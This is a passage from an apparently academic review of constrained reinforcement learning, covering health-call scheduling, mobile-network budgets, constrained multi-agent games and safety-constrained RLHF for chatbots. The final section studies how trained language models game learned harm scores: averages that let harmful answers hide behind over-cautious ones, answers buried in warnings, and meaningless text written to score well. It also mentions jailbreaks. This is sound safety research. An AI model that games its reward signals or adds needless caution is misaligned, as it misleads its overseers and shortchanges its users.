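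It is also hard to tell whether the ranking neglects particular communities. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN does not collect data on caste or religion. The researchers used education and income as signs of disadvantage in their fairness tests.

### What a guaranteed share costs

A designer can add a minimum for each person. If the 3,000-mother programme reserved 30 of its 150 calls for mothers like Chitra, each of those calls would add 0.25 engaging weeks instead of 1.5. The total benefit would fall by about 17%, from 225 engaging weeks to 187.5.

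Li and Varakantham require a minimum number of interventions for each person in every window of $L$ steps. Their algorithm follows the index until someone is about to fall short of that minimum, then gives that person a place that would have gone to a lower-ranked choice. In simulation, windows of 30 steps or more preserved most of the benefit. A 15-step window reduced it substantially because the guarantee used so much of the capacity.

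Herlihy and colleagues instead give each person a fixed probability of selection, never below a chosen minimum, and set these probabilities to maximise the total time spent in the good state. A sampling procedure then draws exactly the permitted number of people in each step. They compared this method with a simpler rule that guarantees everyone one intervention per window, at a random time, and otherwise follows the index. The simulations had 100 people, 20 interventions per step and 180 steps.

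| Policy | Minimum per person | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Index alone | none | 100% |
| Minimum probability | 10 on average | 88.7% |
| One per 18-step window | 10 | 90.8% |
| Minimum probability | 18 on average | 80.8% |
| One per 10-step window | 18 | 81.5% |
| Round robin | 36 | 57.0% |

A modest guarantee therefore reduces overall performance much less than equal shares do. The simpler rule performed slightly better at both levels and, by the researchers' own measure, distributed interventions more evenly. It can respond to each person's current state, which the fixed probabilities ignore, but it has no proof of optimality.

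The probability floor also permits long gaps between calls. Someone with the minimum 5.6% chance of a call per step has about an 18% chance of getting no call in any given 30 steps. A guaranteed call by a set deadline would be more useful to a mother in the last months of pregnancy.

### A shared limit that holds only on average

ARMMAN can enforce its cap exactly because one system sees every mother's state and produces one list each week. Other planners must fix each agent's policy in advance and cannot coordinate during execution, for example when rescue teams lose contact. de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, study this case. One method they use, *column generation*, lets a central planner coordinate the agents through prices:

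1. The planner sets a price for each limited resource.
2. For each agent separately, it finds the best policy at those prices and records the policy's expected reward and resource use.
3. A linear program chooses the best probabilities for mixing the recorded policies so that total expected use stays within the limit. Its solution also supplies new prices.
4. The planner repeats the process until the reward from the linear program equals the Lagrangian's upper bound.

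The linear program determines the mixture, which the Lagrange multipliers alone cannot do. In a simulated advertising problem with 1,000 customers, the method took less than a second, but the resulting plan exceeded its budget about half the time.

A plan that uses its whole limit on average should breach that limit about half the time. If 1,000 mothers each have an independent 5% chance of a call in a week with 50 calls available, the expected number of calls is 50, and the probability of needing more is about 46%. With more mothers, the typical excess shrinks relative to the limit, but the probability of exceeding the limit stays close to one half.

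De Nijs and colleagues reduce the limit used for planning. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to rise above its mean. If agent $i$ can use at most $c_i$ units, the real limit is $L$, and the acceptable probability of a breach is α, the planner uses

$$L^*=L-\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\ln(1/\alpha)\,\sum_i c_i^2}\, .$$

The formula in their paper omits the square on $c_i$, which is safe only if no agent can use more than one unit. For calls to mothers, $c_i=1$. With α = 5%, the reduced limits are:

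| Mothers | Calls available | Calls planned on average | Capacity given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 11 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 378 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,613 | 8% |

The bound is very cautious for small groups because it must hold for any distribution of use. With 1,000 mothers, an average of about 40 calls would already keep the breach probability near 5%. De Nijs and colleagues therefore start from the reduced limit, simulate the resulting policies many times, and raise the limit in steps until the breach rate approaches the chosen tolerance. In the advertising problem, this greatly reduced breaches with very little loss of expected value. In a simulation of exploration rovers that share tools, large teams had about a hundredth as many breaches as under the average limit and achieved nearly the same value.

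The tolerance applies to each limit separately, so a 5% chance of a breach each week means an average of 2.6 breaches a year. The bound also relies on the agents' resource use being independent. If a telephone outage stopped thousands of mothers from hearing their messages, they would all enter the not-engaging state together, and policies that call mothers in that state could exceed the cap by far more than the bound suggests.

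## Radio masts and phones: many learning agents under linked budgets

ARMMAN's health calls come from one central list, but in a mobile network, phones and masts that each observe only part of the network may make the decisions, and one device's choice can use up another's budget. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, simulated such a network and compared two ways of penalizing use of its budgets.

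### Twenty-three budgets

The simulation has three masts and 20 phones that move around a square 100 metres wide. An episode lasts 10,000 time slots. In each slot, every phone requests service from one mast, and every mast either serves one of the phones that requested it or switches off. Each mast has enough energy to be on in 60% of the slots. Each phone may change masts at most 149 times, because each change, or *handover*, adds signalling and can interrupt service. There are therefore 23 budgets, one for each mast and phone, and every episode must stay within all of them.

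The budgets are linked because a handover takes two decisions. The phone has to request a new mast, and that mast has to use energy to serve it.

To score an episode, the researchers split it into ten windows of 1,000 slots, take the logarithm of each phone's average data rate in each window, and add the results. Because of the logarithm, a window without service lowers the score sharply. The traditional score uses a single average over the whole episode, so a phone that gets all its data in the first 6,000 slots scores the same as one that gets the same amount spread evenly.

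### Training together, acting apart

The agents learn by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, one neural network observes the whole system, including every estimated data rate and every remaining budget, and learns to predict future reward. The algorithm uses these predictions to judge whether the agents' actions turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the agents no longer need this network. A phone chooses a mast using its own estimated rates, its remaining handovers, the mast it used last and the energy left at each mast. A mast bases its decisions on its own energy and a few details about up to five of the phones requesting service.

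All phones run copies of one policy, and all masts run copies of another. If both policies changed at once, each would adapt to an outdated version of the other. The algorithm therefore updates the phones first, then reweights the data to reflect their new behaviour before it updates the masts.

Every agent receives the same reward, the network's data service minus a penalty for energy and handovers, so at this stage no agent gains at another's expense.

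### One price per episode or one per slot

The first pricing method gives each budget its own Lagrange multiplier and applies the usual update only at the end of each training episode. For the energy of mast $b$, this is

$$\mu_b\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\mu_b+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt K}\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t}e_b(t)-\bar E_b\Big)\Big).$$

Here $e_b(t)$ is the energy used in slot $t$, $\bar E_b$ is the budget divided by the number of slots $T$, $K$ is the number of training episodes, and β sets the step size.

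The second method uses a *virtual queue*, a running total of overspending that changes in every slot:

$$Z_b(t+1)=\max\big(0,\;Z_b(t)+e_b(t)-\bar E_b\big).$$

The queue starts each episode at zero, and its current length is the penalty on each unit of energy used. Handovers have queues of the same form. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues applied almost the same rule to their multipliers during execution, but over epochs of several steps.

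The two methods treat the timing of energy use very differently. Suppose an active slot uses one unit of energy, so the allowance is 0.6 per slot. The queue grows by 0.4 when the mast is on and shrinks by 0.6 when it is off. The table compares two ways of using the whole energy budget. The fixed penalty of 4 per active slot is about the value the multipliers reached in the simulation.

| Schedule | Energy used | Charge at a fixed price | Charge under the queue |
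|---|---|---|---|
| On for six slots in every ten | 6,000 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
| On for the first 6,000 slots, then off | 6,000 | 24,000 | about 7.2 million |

### What the bound leaves open

For the multipliers, Jeong and colleagues prove that

$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}C_i(\theta_k)\Big)\le\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\beta\sqrt K},$$

where $C_i(\theta_k)$ is the expected overspending per slot on budget $i$ under the policy of episode $k$, and $\mu_{\max}$ is a constant that does not depend on $K$. Four times as many episodes halve the bound. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly inside every budget and that each policy is close to the best one for its prices. It also replaces the measured overspending with its expected value.

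Both schedules in the table use exactly 6,000 units, so $C_i$ is zero for each and the bound does not distinguish them. If every mast followed the second schedule, the network would have no service for the last 4,000 slots. The bound also lets errors from different training episodes cancel out, because it averages them before discarding negative values.

A policy trained with multipliers can still use its budget well, because it observes the remaining budget and the windowed score rewards steady service. In the simulation, the masts stayed on at a nearly constant rate under multipliers, but handovers were less steady. In one multiplier version, phones used handovers faster than the allowance for the first 8,000 slots, while the corresponding queue version followed the allowance closely after about 1,000.

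For the queues, there is a bound at every point within an episode. With energy in units of one active slot, the expected amount spent in the first $n$ slots is at most

$$0.6\,n+\sqrt{2\,(\epsilon_Z+0.5)\,n}\,.$$

The constant $\epsilon_Z$ is large if a mast keeps overspending when its queue is already long. The researchers estimated it from simulated runs, so the bound depends on how the trained policy behaves. For one queue policy, the estimate was 27.7, so the bound allows about 530 slots of overspending halfway through the episode, on top of an allowance of 3,000. For a greedy controller that used the same kind of queue but never planned ahead, the estimate was 463, so the bound allows about 2,150.

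The greedy controller did badly because a queue takes time to build up. Suppose switching a mast on is always worth $G$. A greedy mast stays on until its queue reaches $G$, which takes $G/0.4$ slots. If $G$ is 1,000, the mast first switches off after 2,500 slots. If $G$ is 3,000, the queue would need 7,500 slots, but the mast runs out of energy after 6,000. Multiplying the queue by 8 before using it as a price would shorten the 7,500 slots to about 940.

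### Ten episodes against seventy

The researchers trained the queue policies for 10 episodes, and one was near its final performance after the first. Most of the multiplier policies needed 70 episodes for their multipliers to settle, because a multiplier can be updated only once per episode.

Under the default budgets, the extra training made little difference to the final score. With the windowed reward, the queue policy scored slightly higher than the multiplier policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of reward affected data rates more than the choice of price did.

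The two methods gave different results under tighter budgets. The table gives the percentage of slots in which all three masts were off, for policies trained on the windowed reward.

| Setting | Queue | Queue × 4 | Queue × 8 | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.0% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Energy for 50% of slots | 17.2% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Episode of 2,000 slots | 16.4% | 10.5% | 8.3% | 5.4% |

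With less energy or a shorter episode, the original queue price rises too late and the masts run out of energy, whereas a multiplier applies its full price from the first slot. Scaling up the queue price closed most of the gap between the two policies, and under the default budgets the queue policy then scored significantly higher than the multiplier policy. Scaling the price by a factor of 16 left some energy unused.

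The comparison of 10 episodes for queues with 70 for multipliers doesn't include the search for a good scale. Trying four values would take 40 episodes, and the best value depends on the budgets. Multipliers also need suitable step sizes. Jeong and colleagues recommend multipliers for short episodes in which outages matter most, despite the longer training, and suggest starting with queues otherwise.

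### Almost every episode broke a budget

All these results come from policies with *action masking*, a simple shield that removes actions the remaining budget can't cover. A mast without enough energy for another slot has to switch off. A phone with no handovers left can request only the mast it used last.

When the researchers removed the mask from the trained policies, at least 96% of episodes broke an energy or handover budget under every learned method. Neither the multipliers nor the queues reliably kept the network within its budgets on their own. This is the paper's most important result for anyone planning to deploy such a system, because the problem would not show up in a training log with stable multipliers.

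The figure is less surprising given that there are 23 budgets. If they were independent, a 13% chance of breaking each one would mean that about 96% of episodes broke at least one. As with the shared cap on calls, use that averages close to a limit will often exceed it. Jeong and colleagues report how often episodes failed but not by how much, and an episode would count as a failure if one phone made 150 handovers instead of 149.

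The mask guarantees that any policy stays within the budgets, but it does not spread their use over time. With the mask, a simple rule that always used the strongest signal stayed within every budget but caused outages in 40% of slots. Its traditional score was about as good as those of several learned policies. Its windowed score reflected the outages, at −70.9 compared with −23.0 for the best learned policy before scaling.

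Linked budgets can also make one mask interfere with another, even when every budget is met. If a phone has used all its handovers and the mast it last switched to has run out of energy, the phone gets no service for the rest of the episode, even if a neighbouring mast has energy to spare. Training didn't cover this situation, because the researchers switched the mask off during training so that overspending would affect what the agents learned.

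The study is a simulation in which each mast serves one phone at a time. As in the cooling example, switching equipment on and off does not itself count against the energy budget, so the budget would not discourage a mast from doing so thousands of times.

### Using what someone else saves

Masts owned by competing companies would not share a reward. A *constrained Markov game* models this case as a CMDP with several agents, each with its own reward, and at least one limit that may depend on all the agents' actions. Because no single policy is best for everyone, researchers usually look for a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies that meets the limits and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, unless the change breaks a limit.

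Suppose companies A and B each have a mast at the same site, where the supply is limited to 10 kilowatts. Each mast would like all 10, and its loss is half the square of its shortfall. This is a simplified version of a game in the appendix of Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Who Bears the Burden?*

| | A's power | B's power | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
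| B cuts back | 5 | 2 | 12.5 | 32 |
| A uses the slack | 8 | 2 | 2 | 32 |

B's saving leaves 3 kilowatts of slack, and A's best response is to take all of it. This returns the site to its limit, so total power use has not fallen. B cannot reverse the change alone, because any increase would push the total above 10 kilowatts. The split of 8 and 2 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is every other way of dividing the 10 kilowatts. The limit caps the total but does not determine how A and B share it.

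### One multiplier or one each

In this game, a mast uses $10-p$ kilowatts when its penalty is $p$ per kilowatt. A single multiplier rises until total use falls to 10 kilowatts, which happens at $p=5$, when each mast uses 5.

Giving each mast its own multiplier does not by itself decide which mast should cut back. If both multipliers respond to total power, they receive the same update every time. If they start equal, they stay equal and produce the same split as a single multiplier. Otherwise, the split depends on their arbitrary starting values. For example, if A's multiplier starts at 0 and B's at 6, small updates raise them to 2 and 8, and A ends up with 8 kilowatts.

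Cao and colleagues propose keeping one multiplier λ and choosing how to distribute it. Each agent $i$ pays

$$N\lambda\rho_i ,\qquad \rho_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\rho_i=1,$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the responsibility. Equal shares give the ordinary shared price. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the masts pay 2 and 8, and A gets 8 kilowatts.

That division would be right if A's losses mattered four times as much as B's, for example because A's mast serves a hospital. The weighted loss would be $4\times2+32=40$, compared with 62.5 for an equal split. So the same division can come from a sensible policy or from A using what B saved, and we could not tell which from the total power use.

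For a class of well-behaved games, Cao and colleagues prove that as the shares change, the agents move smoothly between equilibria and still meet every binding limit exactly. Neural networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions, so in practice the method runs several short trial continuations of training, estimates how the shares affect the agents' combined reward, adjusts the shares, and then resumes the real training.

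In one test, three simulated buildings shared a limit on how far their combined electricity use could exceed a cap. Individual multipliers stayed equal and gave exactly the same results as a shared one. Learned shares improved the combined comfort score by 14% with almost the same excess. In a run that the researchers examined closely, the method gave larger shares to the two buildings that were too cold, where using less cooling also improved comfort.

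The gain is fragile, and each result averages only three training runs. When the researchers changed the method's settings one at a time, all six alternatives exceeded the electricity limit on average, and three had lower comfort scores than equal shares.

In a driving test with four cars, individual multipliers produced a higher combined reward than a shared one but averaged 1.34 safety events per thousand steps, above the limit of 1. Learned shares averaged 0.89 events and earned slightly more reward, although rewards varied widely between runs.

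### Taking turns

A shared limit causes another problem when agents learn simultaneously. If A and B share a limit of 10 kilowatts and each uses 4, each sees 2 kilowatts of slack. If both increase their use by 2, the total is 12 kilowatts, which exceeds the limit.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) avoids this for agents with a common reward by updating them one after another. Each agent takes a step like that of CPO, the single-agent method from the robot tests, and accounts for the changes earlier agents have made. If A takes the 2 kilowatts of slack, none is left for B. In theory, the method improves the reward and satisfies the constraints at every iteration.

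Its practical version, MACPO, relies on approximations. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that, because of sampling errors and the approximations, a neural network's updates do not guarantee that every episode meets the limit. The same 2021 paper introduced a multiplier version, MAPPO-Lagrangian. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAPPO-Lagrangian needs less computing time on most of the difficult tasks but gives no hard guarantee.

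Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, use turns for agents with different rewards. Their method applies to *potential games*, in which one common function records every agent's incentives: when an agent changes its policy, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's own reward. Starting from policies that meet the limits, each round has two steps:

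1. Each agent calculates a nearly optimal policy for itself, within the limits, while the others stay as they are.
2. The agent with the most to gain switches to its new policy, and the rest do not change.

Each switch raises the common function, so the process eventually reaches an approximate equilibrium, and every policy along the way meets the limits. The equilibrium can still be very uneven. If the two companies start at 2 kilowatts each, whichever switches first moves to 8, and the other stays at 2.

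### A coin that two agents cannot share

Alatur and colleagues developed this method because multipliers can fail in such games, even when the agents have the same reward. Their example has two agents with two actions each. With masts that choose low or high power, the numbers are:

| Choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 3 | 0 |
| One low, one high | 2 | 0 |
| Both high | 4 | 1 |

The average cost may be at most 0.5. If the masts could see the same coin flip, they would both choose high on heads and low on tails. This earns 3.5 and meets the limit exactly.

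Under decentralised execution, each mast chooses at random, independently of the other. If they choose high with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the expected reward is $3-x-y+3xy$ and the expected cost is $xy$. Their best option is to set both probabilities to about 0.71, which earns only 3.09 because their choices now sometimes differ.

The dual value is still 3.5, so there is a duality gap of 0.41. At the optimal multiplier of 1, both masts choosing low and both choosing high are equally good, but both choosing high has twice the permitted cost. A learner on the power grid could also end up at a bad extreme, but there the right mixture was among the tied policies. Here the mixture with a reward of 3.5 requires coordination that the masts do not have.

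The zero-gap proof for a single agent depends on averaging occupancy measures. Averaging "both low" and "both high" gives the shared coin, which no pair of independent policies can reproduce. Chen, Zhou and Huang prove in *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this can leave a gap in cooperative problems in general. They also propose a method without multipliers, but a different gap limits its convergence, and they find that neither it nor the method with multipliers always does better.

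Some results look more favourable. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves a zero duality gap for teams whose members see only part of the situation, but the proof requires a convex set of policies. Independent policies do not generally form one, because mixing two pairs of independent policies does not generally give another independent pair. Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, return to primal-dual methods for potential games. Closing the gap for independent policies requires a stronger condition than the usual one, that a strictly safe policy exists, because the example meets that condition when both masts choose low and still has a gap.

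Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with multipliers in cooperative games were promising, despite the gap in theory. If their own method started with both masts on low power, it would stop there with a reward of 3, because neither mast gains by switching alone.

### Equilibria that agents can find

An equilibrium may not exist if each agent has its own limit that depends on the others' actions, because some agents' choices can leave another with no permissible action. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, prove that an equilibrium exists when all agents face the same limits and certain conditions hold, mainly that each agent's own problem is concave when the others' actions are fixed. However, even finding a combination of actions that meets the limits can be NP-hard, so their learning method starts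 from a combination that already meets them.

The method adds a *log barrier* to each agent's reward, a term proportional to the logarithm of the remaining slack. It falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, which keeps carefully chosen steps inside the limit. In potential games, the agents can all update at once without communicating and still reach an approximate equilibrium, provided they know exactly how their rewards and the limits respond to small changes. In the example with the two companies, the barrier penalizes both masts at the same rate for using up slack, so they would approach 5 kilowatts each even from an unequal start.

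A common way of choosing among equilibria would also give an equal split. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) focuses on *variational* equilibria, which are easier to characterise than generalised Nash equilibria as a whole. In a variational equilibrium, every agent faces the same multiplier on a shared limit. The split then follows from a mathematical convention that makes no allowance for a hospital.

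*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method for games with many steps. Agents don't need to take turns or have a coordinator, and each observes the shared state and its own actions and rewards. The guarantee again covers only potential games and depends on technical conditions on the limits.

Outside such special classes, finding a Nash equilibrium in a constrained Markov game is PPAD-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022) therefore uses a different solution concept, the *correlated equilibrium*. A coordinator draws a joint action at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent can gain by deviating from its instructions. A primal-dual method can find such an equilibrium in polynomial time. Its duality gap and constraint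 violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations.

For the two masts, the coordinator could simply be a list of random numbers that both received before deployment. The masts could then match their choices without communicating and earn 3.5.

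## Language models: a harm limit averaged over prompts

Developers who want a chatbot to avoid harmful answers can't measure harm directly, the way mobile network operators can measure devices' energy use and handovers. They instead train a second model to score the harm in the chatbot's answers, and they limit the average score across prompts.

### Two scores for every answer

Developers commonly improve language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) formulates this as a CMDP. The prompt is the starting state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is an episode.

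Crowdworkers compared the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or harmful, using 14 categories such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. The reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness comparisons. A *cost model* $C$ learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the labels, by minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

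where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers and $y_l$ the less harmful. The label $s$ is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two answers, and the other two push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

Scores have no fixed minimum. If both answers are safe, the more cautious one still gets a lower cost.

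### From every answer to the average answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit they wanted:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x,y)\le 0\;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y .$$

They then replaced it with an expected-cost constraint, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d .$$

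The limit $d$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to control the probability of a harmful answer. The multiplier follows

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar C_k-d\big),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero.

Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that often gave harmful answers. From the second round, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also found the final model more helpful. Fixed penalties did worse at all seven weights the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

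This is good evidence that the training worked, because people measured the harm. But the limit on average harm would have permitted a much worse model.

### How caution pays for harm

Suppose half the prompts ask an ordinary question about a medicine, and the other half ask how to break into someone's bank account. The model can answer each kind of question in two ways.

| Prompt | Answer | Reward | Cost |
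|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Plain answer | 5 | −2 |
| Medicine | Answer buried in warnings | 4 | −10 |
| Bank account | Refusal | 0 | −4 |
| Bank account | Instructions | 6 | 5 |

The instructions earn the highest reward because the reward model scores only helpfulness. Without a limit, the best policy gives plain answers and instructions, with an average reward of 5.5 and an average cost of 1.5.

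There are two ways to lower the average cost. Adding warnings to a medicine answer lowers the cost by 8 and the reward by 1 unit, while refusing a bank prompt lowers the cost by 9 and the reward by 6. The optimiser therefore adds warnings first.

| Limit | Medicine answers with warnings | Bank prompts given instructions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 37.5% | 100% | 5.31 |
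| Average cost at most −3 | 100% | 89% | 4.67 |
| Every answer at most 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.50 |

Tightening the average limit from 0 to −3 makes every medicine answer over-cautious but prevents only about one in nine of the harmful answers. A model that gives plain medical answers and refuses every bank prompt also has an average cost of −3. The same average can therefore occur with no harmful answers or with 44% of all answers harmful, so $d$ alone does not control the probability of harm.

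Setting the cost to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one would remove the incentive to add warnings and make $d$ a limit on the share of harmful answers. However, all the harmful answers could be responses to one kind of prompt.

### Counting only the harmful answers

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem *safety compensation*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. Their method, RePO, charges only for positive costs:

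$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(0,\,C(x,y))\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

The last term, which Safe RLHF also uses, discourages the model from moving far from its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example above, ignoring that term, warnings no longer gain anything, and refusing the bank prompts becomes the best choice once λ exceeds 1.2.

With each batch, the penalty λ grows by a multiple of the batch's average positive cost, up to a set maximum, and it never falls. Peng and colleagues point out that λ is not a Lagrange multiplier. The usual duality theory requires some policy to stay strictly inside the limit, which is impossible here because an average of $\max(0,C)$ cannot be below zero. This average counts individual bad answers, unlike the positive-part violation for training policies.

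They trained Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that accompanied Safe RLHF, and used the cost and reward models that Dai and colleagues released. In Alpaca-7B's last training steps, training with the averaged constraint still left about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 unsafe, while RePO left only a few.

"Unsafe" here means the learned cost model scored the answer above zero, and nobody checked those answers by hand. RePO trains directly to reduce these scores, so it has an advantage on this measure. Peng and colleagues tested the finished models in two other ways.

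| Model | Training | Average cost | Unsafe according to cost model | Unsafe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 56% | 76% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9% | 49% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 9% | 31% |

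The compensation is clearest in the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost is far below zero even though 23% of its answers have a positive cost. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers tested the model that Dai and colleagues had published, and only 9% of its answers were unsafe by this measure. The one-third figure therefore applies to particular training runs, not to Safe RLHF in general.

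The two columns of unsafe answers are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o judged a different set of prompts, mostly from datasets of hateful, malicious or physically dangerous requests. GPT-4o was not used in training, so its judgments are better evidence that RePO helps. They also show that a model trained under a rule against every positive score can still give many harmful answers to other prompts.

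### Stronger guarantees about the same average

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the model must pass before release:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
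3. Run the trained model on the $m$ test prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound,
$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$
where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.
4. Release the model if $U\le 0$. Otherwise report that no solution was found.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure does not release a model whose expected cost is above zero. This guarantee assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set, and that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains. Chittepu and colleagues warn that prompts may change and that people may rephrase requests to evade detection.

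The guarantee still applies only to the average cost. Suppose half of the answers to 4,000 test prompts have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5. The mean is −2.5, the standard deviation is 7.5, and with δ = 0.1 the upper bound on the mean is about −2.35, so the model passes easily even though half of its answers are harmful.

In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never released a model that failed on a large held-out dataset. This fits the theory but only just rules out a failure rate of 10%, which would produce no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time.

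Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier and use a fixed penalty λ on any excess in the average:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a penalty λ of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the optimal policy's average cost at most ε above the limit, and that policy earns at least as much reward as the best permissible policy. If rewards can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, which the theorem also allows, the penalty may have to be twice as large. The researchers chose a moderate λ by experiment without using $R_{\max}$, so the theorem does not bound the excess in their models.

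The formula resembles RePO's but can give very different results, because it averages costs before taking the maximum, whereas RePO discards negative costs before averaging. In the medicine and bank example, with a limit of zero, any fixed penalty above 0.125 produces the first row of the table, with instructions for every bank prompt. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer. That expectation covers the training prompts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee safety against new *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards.

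### When the cost model is wrong

All four methods use a learned score to measure harm. The cost models in *Safe RLHF* agreed with crowdworkers' safety labels on 84.5% to 95.6% of test answers, depending on the round. They agreed with crowdworkers about which of two answers was more harmful only about 75% of the time. The labels are also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time.

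For a limit on harm, where the cost model puts zero matters as much as how it ranks answers. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons. The training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, and zero need not be the line between safe and harmful. Their test can therefore certify that the average score is below zero without establishing that the average answer is safe.

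Other errors make a model too cautious. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer calls this unrealistic without a lockpick and suggests a locksmith, but Safe RLHF's cost model scores it as unsafe. The cost model does the same to a refusal that calls a request "dangerous and unethical". If the cost model reacts to such words, training discourages harmless answers and even good refusals.

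They then took 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model. That model's own cost model rated only 94 of them safe, while their new cost model, trained on safety labels without comparisons, rated 786 safe. A human expert agreed on 714 of those 786. By the expert's judgment, the older cost model had wrongly flagged at least 628 answers.

This result comes from the developers of a rival method, who built the prompt set, and it is hard to reconcile with the results of Peng and colleagues. Their version of the cost model passed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers to different prompts. The error rate evidently depends heavily on the prompts, and perhaps on the version of the cost model.

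Pandit and colleagues say the cause is that comparisons outnumber safety labels. Five answers form ten pairs but have only five labels. In the loss that Dai and colleagues published, however, every pair includes the labels of both answers, so comparisons and labels increase together. The explanation may still apply to other ways of weighting the data.

The new cost model has its own bias towards caution. Any information with a possible malicious use is labelled unsafe in its training data, whatever the user's purpose, so the model would probably classify a realistic lock-picking scene as unsafe.

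Language models can also exploit learned scores. Peng and colleagues adjusted the scale of the reward and cost signals partly to stop models from writing meaningless text that might score well on both. RePO can prevent safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it cannot correct a harmful answer that the cost model scores below zero.

### An average budget for thinking

The length of an answer is much easier to measure than its harm. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every token takes time and computation. Many questions therefore share one limited budget, as the mothers in the health programme shared a limited number of calls.

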